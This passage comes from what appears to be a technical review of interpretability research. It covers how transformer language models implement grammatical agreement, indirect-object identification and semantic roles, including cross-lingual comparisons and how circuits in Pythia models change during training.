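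Node overlap and faithfulness agree well overall, with a correlation of 0.86. Most unrelated tasks had little overlap and near-zero faithfulness, while close variants of one task scored highly on both. At intermediate overlap, however, faithfulness varied. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category a word belongs to, as in completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of the later-year task had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

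For example, suppose circuit A has 58 nodes, and circuit B has the same 58 plus 42 others. Their overlap is 0.58 whether A is compared with B or B with A. But B contains all the nodes required for A's task, while A lacks 42 of the nodes required for B's.

The category circuit is much larger than the others. It was also moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement, which has no obvious connection to naming categories. A transfer test is therefore less convincing when the circuit is large, since the whole model would pass every such test.

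Overlap also gives every part equal weight, even though some matter far more than others. The edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP is essential for agreement. Ordinary edge attribution patching ranked this edge too low, and the resulting agreement circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish the scores.

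The 78% overlap between the circuits for names and colours has the same weakness. The indirect-object circuit has no content gatherers, so it would probably fail on the colour question even though it contains most of the colour circuit's heads. Merullo and colleagues didn't test this. Their intervention is better evidence for a common mechanism than the overlap is.

### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

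*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* looks for shared parts on a much larger scale. It covers seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Mistral 7B, and all 67 phenomena in the minimal-pair benchmark BLiMP. A "unit" is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per layer, has 76,800 units.

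The method resembles one that neuroscientists use to find the brain areas that respond to faces or words. For each phenomenon, the researchers recorded every unit at the last token of 1,000 sentence pairs and took the absolute value. They then computed

t = (mean on grammatical sentences − mean on ungrammatical ones) / √(s_g²/n + s_u²/n)

where s_g² and s_u² are the variances in the two sets and n is the number of sentences in each. The 1% of units with the highest t became the units for that phenomenon. When the researchers ran the search separately on two halves of the data, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance.

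To test whether the units matter, the researchers selected them using half of the sentence pairs, disabled them, and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the remaining pairs. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units disabled | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
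| 1%, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |

The selected units matter more than random ones in every row, but only slightly more in the last two. The third row uses a single average for all units in all layers, unlike ordinary mean ablation.

The results also vary a lot between models. Setting 1% of units to zero lowered Gemma 3 4B's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7. The other five models lost an average of 3.9 points, and DeepSeek lost less than one. The causal evidence is convincing for Gemma and Mistral but modest for most of the rest.

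### What agreement shares

Agreement stood out when the researchers compared the units for different phenomena. Besides subject-verb agreement, BLiMP tests determiner-noun agreement ("these books") and anaphor agreement ("the girls insulted themselves"). The percentages are the average share of selected units that two phenomena have in common.

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
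|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject-verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor | 23% | 15% | 6% |

Phenomena within some of BLiMP's other categories have few units in common. Those involving quantifiers share only 2% of their units with each other, and those involving irregular word forms share 4%. In both cases, this is slightly less than they share with phenomena outside the category. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena in any model. The researchers conclude that these models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a real category in them.

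Another of their controls complicates this conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. The units that responded to these replacements had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers emphasise that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is also about twice the overlap between agreement and the other grammatical phenomena. BLiMP also creates agreement errors by swapping one word for another, so some of the shared units may respond to an unexpected word and have little to do with agreement.

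The filler-gap phenomena share 13% of their units, which seems low given how well DAS directions transferred between constructions. Both results can be right, because the DAS experiments intervened at the filler and the words leading up to the gap, whereas this study measured only the last token of a finished sentence. This study also examined coordinates one at a time, and a direction spread over many coordinates might have few of them in the top 1%.

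The study found units shared between types of agreement but didn't test for transfer, because each ablation removed one phenomenon's units and tested only that phenomenon. A direct test would remove only the units that subject-verb and anaphor agreement share, then check whether this impairs both but not the handling of filler-gap sentences. The researchers describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

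### Agreement units across languages

The same study repeated the search in Russian and Chinese with Gemma 3 4B. Russian agreement phenomena shared about 10% of their units with English agreement phenomena, roughly twice as much as with other English phenomena. For Chinese, the overlap was 2.2%, compared with 1% expected by chance.

The English pattern holds only partly in Chinese, although the researchers say it holds in both languages. Chinese phenomena within one kind of agreement share units, up to 32% for number in anaphors, but different kinds of agreement mostly don't. Chinese puts a classifier between a numeral and its noun, and the choice of classifier depends on the noun's meaning. The units for classifier agreement overlapped by 0.5% with those for other kinds of agreement and by 2.1% with those for unrelated phenomena. Matching a classifier to a noun's meaning may be a different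 problem from matching singular with singular.

The researchers also used MultiBLiMP, a benchmark with sentence pairs for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. The overlap in units between two languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton. For 57 of the languages, a database of grammatical features had enough data to calculate the syntactic similarity of any two. Across 1,586 pairs, the rank correlation between syntactic similarity and unit overlap was 0.46.

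The relationship is moderate, and syntax may not be the cause. Languages with similar syntax are often related, so they also tend to share vocabulary, word endings and sometimes a script, any of which could lead a model to use the same units. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁸³, also overstates the certainty, because each language appears in dozens of pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

### Indirect objects in English and Chinese

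In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits in English and Chinese. They translated the indirect-object sentences into Chinese and tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that gets at least 95% right in each language.

They first estimated how much each head contributes to the residual stream, using a method that doesn't need a second sentence for comparison. Over 50 sentences in each language, they counted how often each head's contribution was large. The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English indirect-object task and an English past-tense task. The 0.48 is high for two unrelated tasks, probably because some heads are active in almost any text, so only the difference between the two correlations is evidence of a shared circuit.

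Path patching and the tests that Wang and colleagues devised for each class of head showed more specifically that most of the important heads in BLOOM were the same in English and Chinese and had the same roles, from duplicate-token heads to name movers. Zhang and colleagues did not test transfer between the languages, for example by patching the S-inhibition output from an English sentence into a Chinese one.

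GPT-2 small and CPM, a Chinese model of the same architecture, have largely similar circuits. Because they are separate models, their circuits can be compared only by the roles their components play. CPM has no negative name movers, but its head 11.2 suppresses the repeated name, as does head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium. The behaviour of the negative heads therefore seems to vary more between models than the rest of the circuit does.

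Zhang and colleagues present the indirect-object result as evidence that models handle the same syntactic process with the same circuitry. But the circuit depends heavily on repetition, which is the same in any language, so the similarity may not involve much syntax.

### Where the languages differ

For a task that differs between the languages, Zhang and colleagues used sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". A Chinese verb has the same form in both sentences, so the model only has to repeat it. They switched to Qwen2-0.5B, which is better at the Chinese version, and removed three groups of components:

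| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | Present-tense verbs rise 83 places in the model's ranking | The right verb rises 5 places |
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | Past-tense verbs fall 142 places | Verbs fall 202 places |
| MLPs of layers 20 to 23 | Right verb ranked first in 18% of cases, down from 58% | 24%, down from 25% |

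The model needs the copy heads in both languages. These heads raise the scores of the verb, its other forms and related words. Only in English does it also need the late MLPs and the past-tense heads, which lower the score of the present-tense form. With the late MLPs removed, Qwen2 ranked the past form above the present form in only 47% of English cases, which is about chance.

So the model has a shared component for choosing the verb and adds others when the language requires an ending. However, the past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with a suffix that marks a completed action, and they represent past tense even when the input is Chinese. The Chinese results are also weaker because Qwen2 ranked the right verb first only about a quarter of the time, even with every component in place.

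### A literature mostly about English

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) shows that such multilingual comparisons are unusual. It reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers up to July 2025, of which 69% test only English and 91% include English. Nearly a third of the results concern BERT, and 58% concern BERT or one of its variants. BERT reads a sentence in both directions, so these results may not apply to GPT-style models, which process each word without access to the words after it.

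The coverage of phenomena is just as uneven. Most studies examine agreement, parts of speech and sentence structure, and few examine filler-gap dependencies, binding or ellipsis. The finding that agreement shares more units than other phenomena comes from a benchmark that covers all of these, so it is less affected by this imbalance. But for phenomena other than agreement, there are far fewer circuit studies to check it against. Outside English, even the evidence on agreement is narrow. In the review's data on 113 languages, 77% of the accuracy scores for agreement and related phenomena come from the study that introduced MultiBLiMP, the benchmark used in the 57-language comparison.

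Few of these studies could have shown transfer, because showing it requires an intervention. Graichen and colleagues classify 140 articles as mechanistic, meaning that they examine a model's internal workings. But they find that most research on syntax only observes models, and just 19% uses interventions.

The review also finds that models that do well on one BLiMP category tend to do well on the others, and interprets this as a sign of general syntactic ability. The correlation is compatible with the absence of general-purpose syntax units, because a larger model with more training data could improve on every category by learning a separate mechanism for each phenomenon.

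## Agreement circuits followed through training

Most of the circuits described so far were found in models that had finished training. Such a circuit might be a lasting part of how the model does a task, or it might depend on when training stopped. The Pythia models are well suited to testing this because EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints, or copies, of each model during training. Training takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total.

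### Stable steps, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits at each checkpoint in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects ("The keys on the cabinet"), choosing a later year, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They ranked the edges with a gradient method and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

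Models of different sizes mostly learned a given task after a similar number of tokens. In the indirect-object task, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as performance improved or just before. The heads in this role later changed. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model still did the task as well as before because other heads took over.

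To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the researchers traced the indirect-object circuit by hand in the fully trained Pythia-160m. They then measured how much of each step the known kinds of head account for at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. For example, they divided the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers by that of all earlier heads. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed.

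This is good evidence that the same kinds of head keep performing the task, but weaker evidence that they keep performing it in the same way. The researchers reclassified the heads at every checkpoint and counted whichever ones passed the tests, so they could have missed a change in the signals between heads, like the difference Ge and colleagues found between the two orders of the names.

Tigges and colleagues ran this test only on indirect objects. For agreement, they report when the behaviour appears and how the list of components changes, but not what the components do. Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of nodes for both agreement and indirect objects.

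*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a less reassuring result on indirect objects. It followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, over about 4 trillion tokens of training. A circuit with 30% of the model's components had a necessity of 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage. This fell to between 9% and 13% after a short final stage on about 51 billion tokens of curated data, little more than 1% of the total. Indirect objects were one of the two tasks on which the model's accuracy changed most during training, so the circuit may have changed because the behaviour did.

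### Two scores for part of a circuit

Yao and colleagues followed agreement down to individual neurons in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. Their main test sentences have a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "The guard near the doctors".

Their two scores use an agreement gap, G. Take a base sentence and a source sentence that differ only in the number of the subject. G is the log probability of the verb that suits the base sentence minus that of the verb that suits the source sentence, averaged over many pairs. It should be positive when the model reads the base sentence and negative when it reads the source. For a set of components C, the scores are

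necessity = (G_base − G_(C ← average)) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_(C ← source)) / (G_base − G_source)

The arrows mean that the experimenters run the model on the base sentence and replace C's activation with either its average or its value on the source sentence. In the finished Pythia-1b, G is 3.48 on the base sentences and −3.48 on the source sentences. Replacing the final circuit's activations with their averages lowers G to 0.76, so the necessity is 2.72 / 3.48, or 78%. Replacing them with their values on the source sentences lowers G to −2.29, so the sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

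Necessity is roughly 1 minus the score on the complement test of Marks and colleagues. The relation is exact if a model with everything averaged favours neither verb, in which case the complement score is 0.76 / 3.48, or 22%.

Sufficiency is further from faithfulness, because the rest of the model keeps running on the base sentence. It measures whether the circuit can outweigh the rest of the model, and the circuit may still depend on parts outside it. Yao and colleagues chose this score because it is hard to say what the complement of a single head should be. Since the two gaps are mirror images, a sufficiency of 50% only cancels the model's preference, and the average preference switches to the other verb above that.

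### Fewer neurons and a new head

At step 512, all the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, and each got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1b was right on 99.0% of pairs and the median Pythia-410m run on 96.9%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%. All of the finished Pythia-1b's errors are on sentences where a second noun differs in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues suspect that this noun attracts the verb, but find the decline "somewhat mysterious".

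The models may have encoded the subject's number before they used it to choose verbs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that a probe could identify the subject's number almost perfectly at training step 512 in Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, when their verb choices were still no better than chance. By step 1,000, the verb choices had begun to improve in sentences with a prepositional phrase.

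Yao and colleagues then asked how many neurons at the subject's position are needed to control agreement. They ranked the neurons with RelP and found the smallest number of top-ranked neurons for which necessity and sufficiency both reach 50%. They also scored each attention head at the position where the model predicts the verb. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The table gives the results for Pythia-1b.

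| Step | Subject neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons falls steeply after the model has learned the task, but nearly all of the drop happens in the first eighth of training. After step 18,000, the count rises and falls again. These counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

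If RelP ranked neurons badly at early checkpoints, the early circuit would also look too large. Yao and colleagues tried a version of RelP that lets a neuron's effect pass through later MLPs, and the top 16 neurons again mattered far more at the end of training than at step 2,000. This makes the result more credible, although a fault common to both versions would affect both rankings.

The head takes longer to change than the neuron count does. L13H7 overtakes the two heads in layer 15 by step 18,000 and keeps gaining until the end of training. All 21 subject neurons needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 needed at step 8,000, and 18 of them are still in the final set.

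To see which head each neuron works through, the researchers used a variant of path patching. They swapped the neuron's activation, once with a head blocked and once without, and attributed to that head whatever effect the blocking removed. Early in training, most of the relevant neurons worked through L15H7. Later, many worked through both L15H7 and a new head, L13H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7. The new head seems to have replaced L15H7 in using a signal that the neurons were already producing.

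The two heads in layer 15 read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject, but by the end of training L13H7 also reads it from the preposition ("near"), which contributes about half as much to the head's effect as the subject does. Filler-gap information also began to pass through intermediate words as the same model trained.

### Ten more training runs

The Pythia-410m runs test how much of this history would happen again:

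| Run | Subject neurons, step 2,000 | Subject neurons, final | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, final | Final head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 766 | 12 | L22H11 | L22H11 | 65.2% |
| Seed 1 | 462 | 6 | L19H15 | L19H15 | 80.7% |
| Seed 2 | 345 | 48 | L23H10 | L21H9 | 33.9% |
| Seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 30 | L23H11 | L23H0 | 52.5% |
| Seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 255 | L17H8 | L22H6 | 71.3% |
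| Seed 5 | 477 | 29 | L20H15 | L20H15 | 87.6% |
| Seed 6 | 569 | 8 | L21H6 | L22H4 | 56.2% |
| Seed 7 | 473 | 14 | L17H3 | L17H3 | 50.9% |
| Seed 8 | 467 | 14 | L22H7 | L16H13 | 48.6% |
| Seed 9 | 472 | 58 | L23H1 | L16H14 | 32.4% |

The number of neurons needed falls in every run between step 2,000 and the end of training, usually by a factor of ten or more. In seeds 2 and 9, though, the final number is more than twice the lowest reached. These two runs also have the weakest leading heads, so their signal may be spread over more routes.

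The change of head is less regular. The set of three most important heads differs between the two checkpoints in every run, but the leading head changes in only six of the ten. Training went wrong in two of those six. Four of the other eight runs keep the same leading head, so the switch in Pythia-1b is common but not a normal stage of learning agreement.

Seeds 3 and 4 both had loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Their neuron counts jumped at the same time, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, other neurons replaced all 12 of the important neurons in seed 3 and all but one of the 35 in seed 4. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to do agreement and had to relearn it. Seed 3 never lost that ability, so measuring only its accuracy would have missed the change in its neurons.

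### Possible reasons for the change

Yao and colleagues compare this history to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution, often a sparser one. Pythia's internal changes are similar, but it could already handle nearly all of the test sentences by step 2,000, so no late improvement in behaviour accompanied the new circuit.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes delayed generalisation on grammatical tasks early in pretraining. Around that time, a small number of heads begin to attend more to the word that determines the right form, and the strongest heads differ between phenomena. This fits the finding that a few heads handle agreement, but attention weights alone don't show that a head affects the prediction. The paper studies how models first learn a task, so it doesn't explain why the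 circuit keeps changing afterwards.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the first circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful, then acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one. They haven't tested this, and they list the lack of an explanation among the study's limitations.

The position of the heads suggests another reason, at least for Pythia-1b. Layer 15 is the last layer, and in Pythia the attention and MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no neuron can use what a head in layer 15 writes. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 can turn the signal from a head in layer 13 into verb forms. Seeds 2 and 9 also move from a head in the last layer to an earlier one. But seeds 4 and 6 move to a later layer, and seed 3 stays in the last one, so this can't be a general explanation.

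Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at what the changing parts represent. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that learn a single set of features for several checkpoints at once. For each feature, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero at each checkpoint, then calculated

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

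One crosscoder was trained on the middle layer of Pythia-1b at three checkpoints, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Agreement accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens (about step 1,900), but the important features kept changing after that. Some early features respond to word endings such as "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people has 68% of its effect at 4 billion tokens, and a feature for prepositions has 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. The preposition feature may be related to L13H7's growing use of the preposition, but nobody has checked.

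Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models gradually replace features for particular tokens with more abstract ones. Their examples only partly support this, since a feature for the singular noun "woman" matters at the first checkpoint and again at the last. The shares also can't show whether the circuit shrinks, because each compares a feature only with itself.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

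The last part of Yao and colleagues' study builds a small circuit for the finished Pythia-1b. They started with 21 neurons, chosen mainly with RelP and supplemented by hand using DAS, then removed three that made little difference. The remaining 18 neurons and L13H7 work in three steps:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. Neuron 3793 in layer 5, for example, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and other words.
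2. L13H7 carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.
3. Eight neurons there, in layers 14 and 15, raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms.

None of the ten subject neurons responds specifically to singular nouns. The circuit seems to treat singular as the default, which may be a remnant of the early stage when the model always chose singular verbs.

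The head's output has 256 dimensions, but one direction is enough to carry the number signal. Swapping only the direction that DAS found gives a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head and −3% for the other 255 dimensions. When a direction has more effect than the whole head, it can be a sign of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Here the difference is only three points, and the small opposing effect of the other dimensions accounts for it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a different method and also found a single number direction in the output of a Gemma 2B head.

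Only three of the eight neurons in the last step promote the correct verb form. In layer 14, neuron 1160 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while neurons 4146 and 6888 are active after singular subjects and promote singular forms. The other five work against the correct form. Ablating any one increases the agreement gap by 3% to 7%, and ablating all five increases it by 25%. They resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and the function of both is unclear.

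### What the scores test

Yao and colleagues compare the circuit with everything in its scope, meaning L13H7 together with all the neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12 and at the last position in layers 14 and 15. The scope has over 6,000 times as many neurons, but its scores are only slightly higher:

| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| L13H7 and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
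| L13H7 and all neurons in the scope | 83% | 88% |

Much of this success comes from the head, which is in all three rows, so it is fairer to compare how much the neurons add to it. All the neurons in the scope together add 16 points of necessity and 20 of sufficiency. The 18 selected neurons, a tiny fraction of the total, add 11 and 15, around 70% of the possible gain.

However, the combined scores are a poor test of the ten subject neurons. The experimenters overwrite the head at the same time as the neurons, so the neurons can affect the verb only through other routes, such as L15H2. The earlier experiments are better evidence because they changed subject neurons without overwriting the head. Reaching 50% on both scores in those experiments required the 31 highest-ranked neurons, so the ten alone would probably fall short.

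In another test, the researchers left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the scope with those from a different sentence. The agreement gap was 3.68 when that sentence's subject had the same number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. The other neurons therefore seem to carry little information about number, at least when the circuit is intact.

The scope of the analysis leaves out an important part of the mechanism. Replacing the output of the first MLP, in layer 0, with its average at the subject's position does so much damage that Yao and colleagues excluded this MLP. They think it may determine whether the noun is singular or plural, and that the circuit only amplifies and moves the result. Consistent with this, Lepori and colleagues found neurons that register a noun's number in the first MLP of GPT-2 small. The circuit also omits L15H2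 and the neurons at the preposition, both of which carry some of the signal. Yao and colleagues therefore present the circuit as the main route for number, not the complete mechanism.

### New sentences and an adverb

The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on others:

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
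| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No words in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The WikiText row covers 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, each paired with a version in which the researchers switched the subject between singular and plural by hand. These sentences matter most because their vocabulary and structure are much more varied. The circuit also works with 13 new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). Inserting activations from sentences with subject relative clauses into sentences with prepositional phrases gives 97% sufficiency, so activations can also transfer between sentence types.

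The circuit found on simple sentences transfers less well, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59% on the other three sentence types. In "The guard", the model predicts the verb at the subject, so the subject position and the prediction position, which the circuit treats separately, are the same.

The clearest failure comes from adding one adverb. In sentences like "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency falls to 42%, and after the swap the model still scores the original verb higher on average. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase has no such effect, so sentence length alone isn't the cause. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons work only when the verb follows a noun phrase. If so, the model must have other neurons for predicting a verb after "often", and searching at the adverb should find them.

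For now, the detailed account covers one English task in one model. Building it also involved several judgment calls, so another team starting from the same checkpoint might choose a somewhat different set of neurons.

### Circuits for semantic roles

Agreement is a formal rule that mostly ignores meaning, while semantic roles, such as the instrument or destination of an action, depend on it more. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) studies how circuits for eight such roles develop. In one pair of prompts, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with "truck".

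The researchers ranked edges at checkpoints of Pythia-1b and kept the top 200 at each checkpoint. For each of the four roles they report in detail, about 20 heads and MLPs accounted for around 90% of the measured importance at the end of training. They describe these circuits as highly localised and conclude that the circuits develop gradually, without a sudden transition.

These results are hard to compare with the shrinking agreement circuit. Yao and colleagues fixed the size of the effect and counted the neurons needed to produce it. Aljaafari and colleagues fixed the number of edges, so their circuits would be small at any checkpoint, even if the model spread the task over many more connections.

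The evidence on timing is also weak. For three of the four roles, the 95% confidence interval for the main change runs from step 128 to step 10,000, and for the fourth it extends to step 114,000. Intervals this wide are consistent with either a gradual change or a sudden one that the method couldn't locate. For instruments, the best estimate is step 50,000, which lies outside its interval.

Aljaafari and colleagues' table of dates doesn't support their further claim that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it. In the table, the model depends on the instrument circuit from step 32, but the circuit's structure settles at step 128. For time expressions, dependence begins at step 512 and the structure settles at step 5,000. For locations, both dates are step 128, and the circuit for beneficiaries never passes the threshold for dependence. The earliest dates are doubtful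 anyway, because a model can do very little after 32 training steps, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trained models with between 0.4 million and 57 million transformer parameters and looked for neurons that respond to particular roles. Ablating the neurons for the agent, the one who performs the action, worsened performance in the smaller models but improved it in the larger ones. Finding such neurons in a small model therefore doesn't establish what similar neurons do in a larger one.
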